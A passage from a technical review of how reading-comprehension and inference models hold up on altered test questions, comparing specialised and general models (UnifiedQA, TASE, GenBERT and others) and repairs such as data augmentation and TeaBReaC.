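UnifiedQA clearly beats the earlier models on BoolQ and ROPES, ties on Quoref and loses on DROP, with margins of error of about 3 to 4 points. It was not trained on ROPES, Quoref or DROP, which makes its results on ROPES and Quoref impressive. BoolQ was one of its seed training datasets, so only the altered BoolQ questions were new to it.

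The last column shows T5 models of the same size that Khashabi and colleagues each trained on one seed dataset, and these results make it harder to credit UnifiedQA's performance to training on many datasets. One of these models beats UnifiedQA on ROPES, another beats it on Quoref, and a T5 trained only on BoolQ comes within 2 points of it on BoolQ. Picking the best single-dataset model after seeing the results favours these models, since a tester wouldn't know in advance which to choose. UnifiedQA's advantage is that one model does reasonably well on all four sets. The T5 trained on SQuAD 1.1, the best of the single-dataset models on Quoref and DROP, scored 0 on the BoolQ contrast set.

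On Quoref, UnifiedQA's score fell from 63.5 on the original questions to 55.3 on questions that experts had changed. XLNet, another pre-trained language model, had learned from Quoref's own training questions. Its score fell further, from 70.5 to 55.4, and it lost almost all of its lead. On ROPES, UnifiedQA fell from 67.0 to 45.5, so large falls are not limited to specialised models.

The largest version of UnifiedQA scored 32.5 on the original DROP questions and 40.1 on the contrast set, and the four smaller versions also improved. TASE lost 23 points on the same set, so the experts' changes didn't make the questions easier for every model. A more likely explanation is that fewer of the answers are numbers. The experts turned some "how many" questions into "which" questions, and the average answer is 2.1 tokens long, compared with 1.6 in DROP. A model that can find names but can't calculate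 would benefit from that change.

Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022) trained a later version, *UNIFIEDQA-v2*, in the same five sizes but on 20 datasets instead of eight. The additions included DROP, Quoref and ROPES. All five models improved on the BoolQ contrast set, by between 1.6 and 4.6 points, while their scores on the original BoolQ questions changed by less than 1 point. The improvement may come from one of the twelve added datasets rather than from broader training in general, because BoolQ-NP consists of altered BoolQ questions and gave the models practice on much the same kind of change. The researchers leave open whether the gains reflect better understanding or the memorising of common questions.

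### Which size did Geva and colleagues test?

Geva and colleagues don't state which size of UnifiedQA they used. Their released model scored 28.2 on DROP, and the closest of the published versions is the one with 3 billion parameters:

| Version of UnifiedQA | Original DROP | DROP contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 14.6 | 17.2 |
| Base | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Large | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 33.9 |
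| 11 billion | 32.5 | 40.9 |

(For the 11-billion version, Khashabi and colleagues give 40.1 in one place and 40.9 in another.)

The match is only a hint, because the two groups may have scored DROP differently. For datasets of this type, Khashabi and colleagues describe using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Geva and colleagues used F1 with DROP's stricter rule for numbers, so the 11-billion-parameter version could score below 32.5 under their method.

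This uncertainty makes the two sets of results harder to compare. On the DROP contrast set, Geva and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 30, about 10 points below the 11-billion-parameter version that had never trained on DROP. Fine-tuning, a smaller model and stricter marking could each explain part of the gap.

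## Separating architecture, training data and size

Geva and colleagues conclude that models with specialised architectures are more brittle than general-purpose models trained on many datasets. Their scores partly support this for the models they tested, but can't show that architecture is the reason, because READER and TASE differ from UnifiedQA in several other ways.

### How well the conclusion fits the scores

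HotpotQA, the fairest of the three comparisons, provides the best case for it. READER lost a much larger share of its F1 than UnifiedQA did. The other two datasets are less clear:

| Dataset | Altered questions | Share lost by the specialised model | Share lost by UnifiedQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | full set | 39% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | approved by crowd workers | 29% | 19% |
| DROP | full set | 34% | 76% |
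| DROP | approved | 21% | 16% |
| IIRC | full set | 52% | 59% |
| IIRC | approved | 36% | 10% |

UnifiedQA loses the larger share on the full sets for DROP and IIRC, but the smaller share on the approved questions for all three datasets. Much of this difference comes from the higher proportion of yes/no comparisons in those full sets.

Even on HotpotQA, the conclusion doesn't hold for every measure. READER was more consistent than UnifiedQA, at 43.1% compared with 40.2%, and at 39.6% compared with 35.6% on approved questions. READER's higher original score helps its consistency. Most of its losses were also on yes/no questions, so many sets without a yes/no question stayed intact.

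A difference in training data could explain READER's fall just as well as its output heads could. HotpotQA has few yes/no questions, so READER saw few in training, whereas UnifiedQA had already been trained on BoolQ, which contains only yes/no questions.

### Four differences at once

In each of the three comparisons, the models differ in how they produce answers, which pre-trained model they build on, their size and their training data. TASE uses RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. Judging by its DROP score, UnifiedQA may have been the version with 3 billion parameters, which would make it about eight times as large. Repeating the comparison on more datasets wouldn't separate the effects of these differences, because the models would still differ in all four ways.

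One comparison in the same study, between UnifiedQA before and after fine-tuning, keeps the architecture and size fixed. On IIRC, fine-tuning increased the fall in UnifiedQA's score from 8.0 to 29.8 points. TASE's score fell by 36.2 points, only 6.4 more than that of the fine-tuned UnifiedQA. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning added 9.3 points to UnifiedQA's fall, about half the 19.5-point gap between the fine-tuned model and READER. Training can therefore change the fall as much as switching to another kind of model does, although UnifiedQA also started from a lower score before fine-tuning and so had less room to fall.

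### Training data

The leave-one-out test that Khashabi and colleagues ran on UnifiedQA also changes only the training data. These are the scores on some of the datasets, with and without that dataset in the training:

| Dataset removed from training | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 90.2 | 8.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.6 | 47.3 |
| NarrativeQA | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| RACE | 87.3 | 78.5 |
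| OpenBookQA | 86.0 | 77.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| MCTest | 95.0 | 95.6 |

The biggest losses came from removing the only training dataset that covered a particular kind of answer. Without BoolQ, the model seldom wrote yes or no, so it did far worse than guessing on yes/no questions. Without SQuAD 2.0, it had no training examples of declining to answer, and about half of that dataset's test questions are unanswerable. Removing MCTest did no harm, because three other training datasets also had multiple-choice questions.

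These were ordinary test questions, not altered ones. For altered questions, Khashabi and colleagues provide another matched comparison. They trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on NarrativeQA alone and on all eight datasets, and tested both versions on datasets that neither had trained on. The table shows the scores on the original questions, followed by those on the contrast sets that experts wrote:

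| Dataset | T5 trained on NarrativeQA | T5 trained on all eight (UnifiedQA) |
|---|---|---|
| ROPES | 48.1 → 41.7 | 67.0 → 45.5 |
| Quoref | 68.2 → 57.6 | 63.5 → 55.3 |
| DROP | 30.7 → 36.8 | 32.5 → 40.1 |

Training on many datasets (last column) did not consistently make the model more robust. It slightly reduced the fall in score on Quoref but more than tripled it on ROPES, where it added 19 points on the original questions and only 4 on the altered ones.

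A pilot study with the smallest T5 model suggests the opposite. Training on a second dataset alongside BoolQ raised the score from 76.4 to 78.9 on original BoolQ questions and from 53.4 to 61.0 on the contrast set. But the contrast set is small, and Khashabi and colleagues tried several additional datasets and reported the best result for each test, which exaggerates the gains.

Which dataset a model learns from may matter more than how many. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, trained BERT separately on five datasets. In each test set, they then replaced the name of the person, organisation or place in the answer, changing it everywhere in the question and passage. If the passage says that Ashvith wrote the book instead of Michael, a model that reads it should simply answer "Ashvith". These are the percentages of exactly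 correct answers:

| Dataset for training and testing | Original names | Other real names | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

When names were replaced with other real names, Yan and colleagues found a loss of no more than 6% on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and about 20% on SearchQA and TriviaQA. The architecture was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference. People marked the answers in the passages for the first three datasets, while SearchQA and TriviaQA pair questions with web text that contains the words of the answer, whether or not it supports that answer. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such pairs learns to rely on what it has already learned about a name, because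 the passage often doesn't provide enough evidence.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of training data, because each model was tested on questions from the same dataset it was trained on. If a TriviaQA passage never supported the original answer, the new name can't be inferred from it either. Training on SQuAD and testing on renamed TriviaQA questions, and the reverse, would separate the effects of training data and test data. Renaming also leaves the reasoning unchanged, so the result shows that training data can affect robustness, but it doesn't show how much training data matters when the reasoning is altered.

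Pre-training also affects robustness. Yan and colleagues tested RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a model that learned by filling in whole missing phrases. On TriviaQA with the original names, the two scored almost the same, with 78.6 for RoBERTa and 79.1 for SpanBERT. When random letters replaced the names, RoBERTa scored 35.6 and SpanBERT 51.9, although both picked out answers in the same way. T5 also learned by filling in missing stretches of text, so some of UnifiedQA's stability could come from T5 rather than from its question-answering data. Nobody has tested this on the altered questions from Geva and colleagues.

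### Output heads and arithmetic

The two designs differ most in arithmetic. In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) tested whether training could replace the special heads. Their model, GenBERT, uses BERT-base and has no count or arithmetic head. It can still extract a span, but generates any other answer one token at a time.

GenBERT scored 49.3 F1 when trained only on DROP. The researchers also tried training it first on two kinds of generated data. One was a million bare calculations, such as 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21. The other was 2.5 million questions about short passages built from templates, such as how many families a commander recruited in Spain. Either kind alone raised the score to about 68, and both together raised it to 72.3. MTMSN, which has arithmetic heads and an encoder of the same size, scored 72.8.

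They also put GenBERT's trained encoder into MS-TAG, an early version of TASE, which comes close to completing a two-by-two experiment. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers on DROP:

| Model | Without the generated practice | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GenBERT, no arithmetic head | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| MS-TAG, with an arithmetic head | 67.3 | 69.3 |

Without the extra practice, the model with an arithmetic head is 21.2 points ahead. With it, the lead is 0.5. The effect of the architecture therefore depends on the training data, and no single number can say how much the heads are worth. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the two models also differ in how they handle answers with several spans.)

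GenBERT's training didn't make up for every specialised head it lacked. On questions with several answer spans, GenBERT scored 24.2 F1 and MTMSN scored 53.4, because MTMSN has a procedure for returning more than one span. The two models scored equally on DROP but differently on three sets of school arithmetic problems that neither had trained on, where GenBERT got 22% to 28% right and MTMSN got 28% to 33%. Both failed completely on problems that needed more than three numbers.

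GenBERT's scores come from unmodified questions. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering*, altered the questions themselves. They trained four systems on the same 974 arithmetic word problems and tested them on 122 others. T5, BART and GPT-2 are general language models. Graph2Tree is a specialised solver that replaces each number with a placeholder, builds an equation and puts the numbers back afterwards. All four wrote equations, which a program then evaluated. Xu and colleagues also trained a second version of GPT-2 that used placeholders like Graph2Tree's. The table gives each system's original accuracy and its change in percentage points after each alteration:

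| Alteration | T5 | BART | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with placeholders | Graph2Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original accuracy) | 73.0% | 73.0% | 45.1% | 57.4% | 68.6% |
| Numbers written as words | −18.9 | −27.1 | −12.3 | −9.8 | −7.4 |
| Decimals added, such as $20.2 for $20 | −36.9 | −21.3 | −9.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Much larger numbers | −14.8 | −18.0 | −13.1 | 0.0 | −6.6 |
| Irrelevant sentence with a number | −27.9 | −45.9 | −28.7 | −45.9 | −54.6 |
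| Different calculation with the same numbers | −27.9 | −35.3 | −23.8 | −17.2 | −21.9 |

Graph2Tree is the most robust of the four original systems when the numbers change and the least robust when the problem contains an irrelevant number, so it can't be described simply as more or less brittle than a general model. GPT-2 showed much the same strengths and weaknesses when placeholders replaced the numbers, so these probably come from how a system represents numbers rather than from specialisation itself. A system without access to the numbers' values has to select numbers by their position and the surrounding words, and an extra sentence disrupts both.

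The perturbation in the last row is the closest to a change in reasoning. For example, a question about how many emails Jack received in the day becomes one about how many more he received in the morning than in the afternoon. Graph2Tree lost 32% of its accuracy, T5 38%, BART 48% and ordinary GPT-2 53%. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Geva and colleagues' conclusion, though Graph2Tree's lead over T5 is only about seven problems. Xu and colleagues tested only T5 and BART on DROP, so they cannot make the same comparison for reading comprehension.

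They also tested how much it helps to leave the calculation to a program. T5 was right 73.0% of the time when it only had to write the equation, but when it also had to write the result, only 2.5% of its results were right. UnifiedQA's near-zero score on questions that swap addition and subtraction fits this pattern. Geva, Gupta and Berant did train a model, GenBERT, to calculate internally, but it needed millions of examples. They also had to split numbers into separate digits, because the model failed to learn the bare calculations with BERT's usual way of splitting them.

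### Size

Larger models generally answer more altered questions correctly, as the larger versions of UnifiedQA did on the DROP contrast set. But their scores don't necessarily fall less than those of smaller models. When Yan and colleagues replaced names in TriviaQA with other real names, the base and large versions of each model lost almost the same amount: 23.0 and 23.7 points for BERT, 18.1 and 19.7 for RoBERTa, and 16.0 and 15.9 for SpanBERT.

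Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, covered a much wider range. They fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5 families. For each challenge set, they report the best result from any model that scored at least 85 on the ordinary test. These are some of the results for reading comprehension:

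| Challenge set | Best score | Points below the same model's ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 | 9.9 |
| SQuAD with one added misleading sentence, chosen at random | 85.0 | 8.8 |
| SQuAD with the most misleading of several sentences | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| Quoref, after training on SQuAD | 64.1 | 27.7 |
| Harder questions from SQuAD | 92.5 | 1.3 |

Even the best model had trouble with most of these sets. The table leaves out all the other models, though, so it can't show the effect of size.

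Gupta and colleagues' evidence on size comes from the behavioural tests that Ribeiro and colleagues designed for SQuAD and for recognising duplicate questions. All 19 models scored above 89% on ordinary duplicate questions, but the lowest score on the behavioural tests was 51%. Larger versions usually did better within each family, but the gains levelled off well before the models passed all the tests. On several tests, accuracy dropped by 10% from one size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, TüLU 2 and LLaMA 2, did no better on duplicate questions than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

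Comparing the families wouldn't isolate architecture either, since their pre-training also differs. A large model with broad training can still be inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks, including DROP and BoolQ. Its ordinary scores were better than those in Gardner and colleagues' original study of contrast sets, but its consistency on DROP and BoolQ didn't improve as much.

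### When the benchmark explains the result

A model's apparent robustness can also depend on the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied this in language inference rather than question answering. In language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed information instead of changing the reasoning, so a high score after the removal is a warning sign.

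They tested fine-tuned encoders and eight large language models on two benchmarks. MNLI is known to contain shortcuts, such as negative words that often signal a contradiction. The researchers who built ANLI asked people to write sentences that fooled strong models, which leaves fewer shortcuts. To compare systems with different original scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each one kept:

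R = 100 · (s′ − c) / (s − c)

Here s is accuracy on the original sentences, s′ is accuracy on the damaged ones and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. If a model falls from 90% to 60% on a task with three possible answers, R is about 47. After removing every noun, they found these values of R:

| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 68 | 14 |
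| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 70 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept at least 1.5 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI, and usually more than twice as much. The two OLMo models learned from the same data, and the larger one kept only slightly more. The choice of benchmark made more difference than size or the choice between a fine-tuned encoder and a large language model. (RoBERTa's two figures come from different versions of the model, a base one for MNLI and a large one for ANLI.)

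The models could have produced the same pattern by memorising test questions, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used 368 new sentence pairs that no model could have seen. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its shortcuts. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the pairs written to avoid shortcuts. They conclude that the robustness comes from shortcuts in the dataset and not from memorisation.

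Grok 4.7 was the exception on the two older benchmarks. When sentences were damaged, it kept nearly as much accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI, and on undamaged sentences it was more accurate on ANLI, at 77.9% against 71.8% on MNLI. It is unclear whether reasoning made the difference, because the researchers couldn't run the model without it and used only 400 items per task. On the new pairs, Grok 4.7 followed the same pattern as the other models, with 50% on pairs in MNLI's style and 42% on pairs without the shortcuts.

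The study also shows that the form of the answers can distort a comparison. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. It kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing when measured by accuracy alone, but 49% after a correction for its bias towards that answer. UnifiedQA's failure to write "yes" or "no" is a similar problem.

### A matched experiment

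To find out whether specialised heads cause brittleness, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time. The smallest useful design has two kinds of output, two sets of training data and two sizes, or eight models for each target dataset. Training each model three times would take 24 runs for DROP.

A test of how the output method affects robustness should compare two versions of the same pre-trained model that split numbers into tokens in the same way. One version would have TASE's four heads plus READER's options for yes, no and no answer, and the other would write every answer as text. Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder, as GenBERT does, would keep the two versions nearly equal in size.

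One training set contains only DROP. The other adds UnifiedQA's training datasets, except NarrativeQA, because a span head often can't produce its answers. Multiple-choice options can go in the question, where a span head can select them. Models should train for the same number of steps on both sets, so that the broader set doesn't also mean more training.

All eight models should answer the same original and altered questions, with separate scores for yes/no questions. The correct answers shouldn't come from Geva and colleagues' reading model, because that would favour the models with broader training. Contrast sets written by experts avoid this bias, as do the rules that calculate the new answer from the old one.

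For each size, let G be the fall in F1, with a subscript for the output (h for heads, t for text) and another for the training data (1 for DROP alone, m for many datasets). The effect of the heads is then

G_h1 − G_t1 with training on DROP alone, and

G_hm − G_tm with training on many datasets.

If both differences are clearly positive, the heads make the model more brittle regardless of its training data. If only the first difference is clearly positive, broader training removes the disadvantage, much as training on generated examples removed GenBERT's. If both differences are near zero but scores fall less for the models trained on many datasets, the training data is the cause. The original scores should appear next to these differences.

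A simpler test could start with HotpotQA, where the evidence against specialised models is strongest. It would add BoolQ to READER's training and change nothing else. READER's heads can answer the altered questions, since its F1 on them rose to 81.9 after training on generated examples, but the same method produced both those examples and the test questions. If training on BoolQ's questions, which people wrote, also removed most of READER's fall in performance on yes/no questions, the HotpotQA result would be evidence about training data rather than architecture.

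## Repairing the failures with further training

The simplest way to repair a model that fails on altered questions is to train it on more of them. Geva and colleagues did this through data augmentation. They applied their rules to the training questions of DROP, HotpotQA and IIRC, added the altered questions to the ordinary training data and retrained the models.

### Adding altered questions to the training data

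AppendBool, the rule that adds a yes/no comparison, produces so many examples that it would have swamped the other rules. Geva and colleagues therefore capped the number of examples from each rule at 3%, 5% or 10% of the training set, and kept whichever cap gave the best F1 on the altered test questions. IIRC is so small that even the highest cap allows at most about 1,300 examples per rule. Choosing the cap by the test score flatters the results a little, but a choice between three settings is unlikely to explain gains as large as these:

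| Model | Original F1 | Altered, before | Altered, after | Share of the fall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READER on HotpotQA | 82.2 | 49.9 | 81.9 | 99% |
| TASE on DROP | 83.5 | 54.8 | 66.5 | 41% |
| TASE on IIRC | 69.9 | 33.7 | 72.4 | all of it |
| UnifiedQA on IIRC | 50.2 | 20.4 | 40.8 | 68% |

Scores on the original questions hardly changed, so the extra training cost the models little.

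Much of the recovery came from yes/no questions. The AppendBool questions, which are yes/no, make up 77% of the altered IIRC questions. Even if TASE had answered all the others perfectly, it would have needed about 64 on the AppendBool questions to average 72.4, compared with the earlier estimate of only 29 before the extra training. READER had also lost most of its points on yes/no questions. On DROP, where TASE was not scored on yes/no questions, it regained less than half of the points it had lost.

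A score of 64 is better than guessing, so TASE learned more than just to answer "yes" or "no". But the generated questions contain shortcuts of their own. AppendBool usually compares the old answer with a different number, so when it asks whether the two are not equal, the answer is usually "yes". Every answer that ReplaceBool derives from an old one is "no". A model can learn these patterns from the training examples and use them on the test questions, because the same rules generate both.

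UnifiedQA's consistency rose by only 1 to 4 points. Geva and colleagues suggest that it gained less than the specialised models because it had already learned from many datasets and kinds of question.

The IIRC result fits this poorly, because UnifiedQA's F1 doubled there. Fine-tuning on IIRC had made the model less likely to answer yes or no when it should, and the generated questions gave it practice with those answers. UnifiedQA scored 36.5 on the altered questions before any fine-tuning, so about 16 of the 20 points it gained only restored that score. Broad training may leave a model with less to learn from altered questions, but fine-tuning on one dataset can undo some of that training.

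The small rise in consistency is compatible with the large rise in F1, because an IIRC set has about five questions and a model that improves from 20% to 40% of answers correct will still seldom get all five right. UnifiedQA also finished more than 30 points behind TASE, which suggests it still had much to learn.

### No gain on questions written by experts

The improvement disappeared when Geva and colleagues tested the retrained models on the DROP contrast set that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand. TASE's score rose from 60.4 to 61.1 and UnifiedQA's fell from 30 to 29.6, but both changes are well within the margin of error.

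One explanation is that the models learned to handle the rules rather than to reason. Another is that the experts' questions need skills that the rules don't cover. Nearly two-thirds of the experts' variations add a reasoning step or change the order of events. The rules never edit a passage, and the only reasoning step they add is a yes/no comparison. The other 37% of the experts' variations, which reverse part of the meaning, are closer to what ReplaceComp does.

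If TASE had gained 11.7 points on those 37%, as it did on the generated questions, its average would have risen by about 4 points, but it rose by only 0.7. Poor coverage is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though scores for each type of expert variation would be better evidence than this estimate.

### Practice on one kind of change

A more direct test is to train a model on one kind of change and test it on another. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, did this with BoolQ questions that people had edited to reverse the answer. They trained RoBERTa on 9,427 questions each time, 683 of which were edits of a single kind. These are the percentages of correct answers on three kinds of edited test question:

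| Edits in the training data | Test: words replaced | Test: negation changed | Test: phrases replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 |
| Words replaced | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 |
| Negation changed | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 |
| Phrases replaced | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 |

Training on negation raised scores on negation by 10 points and lowered scores on the other two by 2 or 3 points. Training on replaced words also helped with replaced phrases, which are a similar kind of edit, but hardly helped with negation. The losses were larger in language inference, where training on edits that only inserted words lowered accuracy on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%.

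Joshi and He explain this with an example in which one sentence mentions two children eating a pizza and a second says that the two children are eating something. An editor makes the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The words "two children" now appear in both a true and a false sentence, so they seem irrelevant, and the model learns to rely only on the verb. It then misses the change when another editor replaces "two" with "three".

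They also worked this out for a simple linear model. Suppose two groups of features reliably indicate the answer, and the edits change only the first group. Let m be the share of the reliable signal that the first group carries, measured by the squared length of its mean vector. When all features have the same variance and the reliable and misleading features are equally strong overall, training on the edits gives a larger error than training without them if

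m < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

Edits that cover only half of what matters can therefore be worse than no edits. Real models are not linear, but the result suggests that variety matters more than quantity. In the language inference experiments, adding more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset even though the number of examples stayed at 1,400. Beyond about 2,000 examples, adding edited examples without controlling for variety helped less than adding ordinary ones.

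Huang (2020) reached a similar conclusion for language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, and found that edited examples could make a model less robust. But *CATfOOD* (2023) reports a better result for question answering. A RoBERTa reader trained on SQuAD with altered examples generated by language models beat the baselines on five of six other datasets. More varied examples may explain the difference, although these tests used ordinary questions from other sources, not questions with altered reasoning.

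### TeaBReaC: new passages instead of new questions

*Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (2022) describes a second repair, a training set called TeaBReaC. Break, Perturb, Build changes the question and keeps the passage, so any shortcut in the passage remains. If a passage mentions only one kicker, for example, a model can ignore the kicker's name in every question about that passage. TeaBReaC keeps real questions, sometimes swapping a name or number, and pairs them with artificial passages in which skipping a step leads to a wrong answer.

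The method starts with decompositions from BREAK, the collection of questions that people had split into steps. Rules turn each decomposition into a typed program, which is a list of functions that a computer can run. The 44 available functions include "select", "filter" and "count". Each result is labelled as a number, a date or a name, and as a single item or a list. The method then generates made-up facts that fit the program and runs the program to get the answer.

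Take "How many touchdowns did Edward throw in the first quarter?" The program selects Edward's touchdowns, keeps those from the first quarter and counts them. Made-up three-letter names stand for the touchdowns. In this simplified passage, the first two rows follow the researchers' own example and the other two are invented here:

| Statement in the passage | Touchdowns |
|---|---|
| Edward threw | ABC, DXE, FGH, PQR |
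| In the first quarter | ABC, DXE, MNF, IOU |
| Tom threw | RST, UVW |
| In the second quarter | RST, XYZ |

Only ABC and DXE appear in both of the first two rows, so the answer is 2. The passage has three properties that block shortcuts:

- **A step needs the result of the one before it.** A model that ignores Edward and counts every first-quarter touchdown gets 4.
- **Every step changes the result.** A model that ignores the quarter and counts all of Edward's touchdowns also gets 4.
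- **A similar question has a different answer.** Tom threw one touchdown in the second quarter, so a model can't work out the answer from the passage without reading the question.

The finished set has 525,000 multi-step questions with about 900 different sequences of functions. In the source datasets, the ten most common sequences would have made up 70% of the examples. The researchers chose a sequence first and then a question that used it, which reduced that share to 4%. They also generated 30,000 simple examples for each of the 44 functions.

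### What TeaBReaC improved

The researchers trained six text-to-text models on TeaBReaC and then fine-tuned them on DROP. Three were ordinary versions of BART and T5. The others had already had numerical training: NT5 on the generated data that Geva, Gupta and Berant had made for GenBERT, PReasM on questions about Wikipedia tables, and POET on programs and their results. The table shows F1 without and with TeaBReaC:

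| Model | DROP development set | Expert-written set | Break, Perturb, Build set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 72.3 → 81.3 | 53.7 → 61.8 | 51.5 → 59.3 |
| T5-large | 76.1 → 81.4 | 53.4 → 60.1 | 56.4 → 63.2 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 82.0 → 86.7 | 61.8 → 66.8 | 63.6 → 69.7 |
| NT5 (T5-small) | 72.7 → 75.1 | 46.4 → 52.9 | 51.8 → 54.2 |
| PReasM (T5-large) | 80.0 → 83.2 | 57.3 → 60.8 | 56.1 → 64.4 |
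| POET (BART-large) | 79.6 → 82.2 | 58.3 → 64.0 | 55.6 → 60.7 |

The three ordinary models gained 5 to 8 points on both altered sets. The last column uses only questions that crowd workers had approved. The researchers excluded yes/no questions from it because they would have given the retrained models an unfair advantage, since TeaBReaC includes such questions and DROP doesn't.

However, TeaBReaC improved the ordinary models about as much on the original DROP-style questions as on the altered ones, so the gap between the two barely changed. T5-large was 22.7 points worse on the expert-written set than on the development set before TeaBReaC and 21.3 points worse afterwards. BART's gap grew slightly, from 18.6 to 19.5 points. NT5 and POET narrowed the gap more, by 3 or 4 points.

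Numerical training alone had uneven effects. PReasM beat the T5-large model it was built from by about 4 points on the development set and the expert-written set, but not on the Break, Perturb, Build set. POET beat BART-large on all three sets.

The table also casts doubt on how well UnifiedQA represents text-to-text models on DROP. After fine-tuning on DROP, UnifiedQA scored 33.9, less than half the score of NT5, which uses the smallest T5 model. Even without numerical training, T5-large scored 76.1 here and 64.6 in an earlier group's experiments. The researchers attribute much of that 11.5-point difference to splitting numbers into single characters. UnifiedQA may have done worse because Geva and colleagues used a small version, trained it too little or left its numbers unsplit.

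Two further results suggest that the variety in TeaBReaC matters. For T5-large, the simple examples alone added 0.5 to 2.3 points on the altered sets. Including multi-step questions in their natural proportions added another 2.7 to 3.5 points, and balancing the sequences of functions added a further 1.7 to 2.8. Before training on TeaBReaC, T5-large scored 79 on the development set questions with the fewest steps and 58 on those with the most. After training, its score stayed roughly level as the number of steps increased.

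The training also helped on IIRC, which was not one of the six datasets that supplied the questions. Given the right evidence, BART-large's score on ordinary IIRC questions rose from 66.9 to 76.2, though NT5's fell by about a point. The researchers expect smaller gains on HotpotQA because its questions combine steps in simpler ways. They also note that the evidence for better reasoning is indirect, because they can't see whether a retrained model carries out the steps.

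### Why one repair carried over and the other didn't

On the expert-written set, training on TeaBReaC raised scores by 3.5 to 8.1 points, while training on generated perturbations raised TASE's score by 0.7 and lowered UnifiedQA's by 0.4. TeaBReaC's passages without shortcuts could explain its larger gains, but so could several other differences. TeaBReaC is much larger, covers hundreds of reasoning patterns instead of six rules, and gives models a separate stage of training. The two groups also trained different models.

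An experiment could separate these causes by training two copies of the same T5 model, one on each method's data, with equal numbers of examples. It could train a third copy on TeaBReaC's questions with their original passages. If the first two copies did equally well on the expert-written set, the amount of data would most likely explain TeaBReaC's advantage. If TeaBReaC's questions helped only when paired with the artificial passages, the advantage would come from the passages.

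### Training newer models

Recent studies have compared two ways of training on generated problems. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used questions about short computer programs with a hidden number. For example, suppose a program with hidden number r returns r − x when x is 15 or less. When x is larger, it returns x + r if r is below 5, and r times x otherwise. The model is told that the program returned −6 with x = 10 and is asked what it would have returned with x = 20. The model has to work out that r is 4 and then calculate x + r, which gives 24.

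They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, only on programs built from short if-else rules, and tested them on other structures as well. For the version with 7 billion parameters, these are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Test programs | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else rules, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
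| Longer if-else rules | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to every unfamiliar structure. It also improved results on word problems with a hidden quantity, where supervised fine-tuning failed. The contrast is less complete than the paper's summary suggests, since supervised fine-tuning did help with longer rules and with several hidden numbers. The model still answered only 8.1% of the questions about loops correctly.

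Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) come closer to reading comprehension in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on generated puzzles, arithmetic problems and questions about fictional people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The trained models improved on HotpotQA and four other sets of multi-step questions. One of these sets, CofCA, contains existing questions rewritten so that a model can't answer them from memory.

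For two small Qwen3 models, Kabra and colleagues compared the methods using the same arithmetic problems. They also trained a version that earned its reward just for marking its answer in the required format. The F1 scores on HotpotQA were:

| Model | Before training | Format only | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
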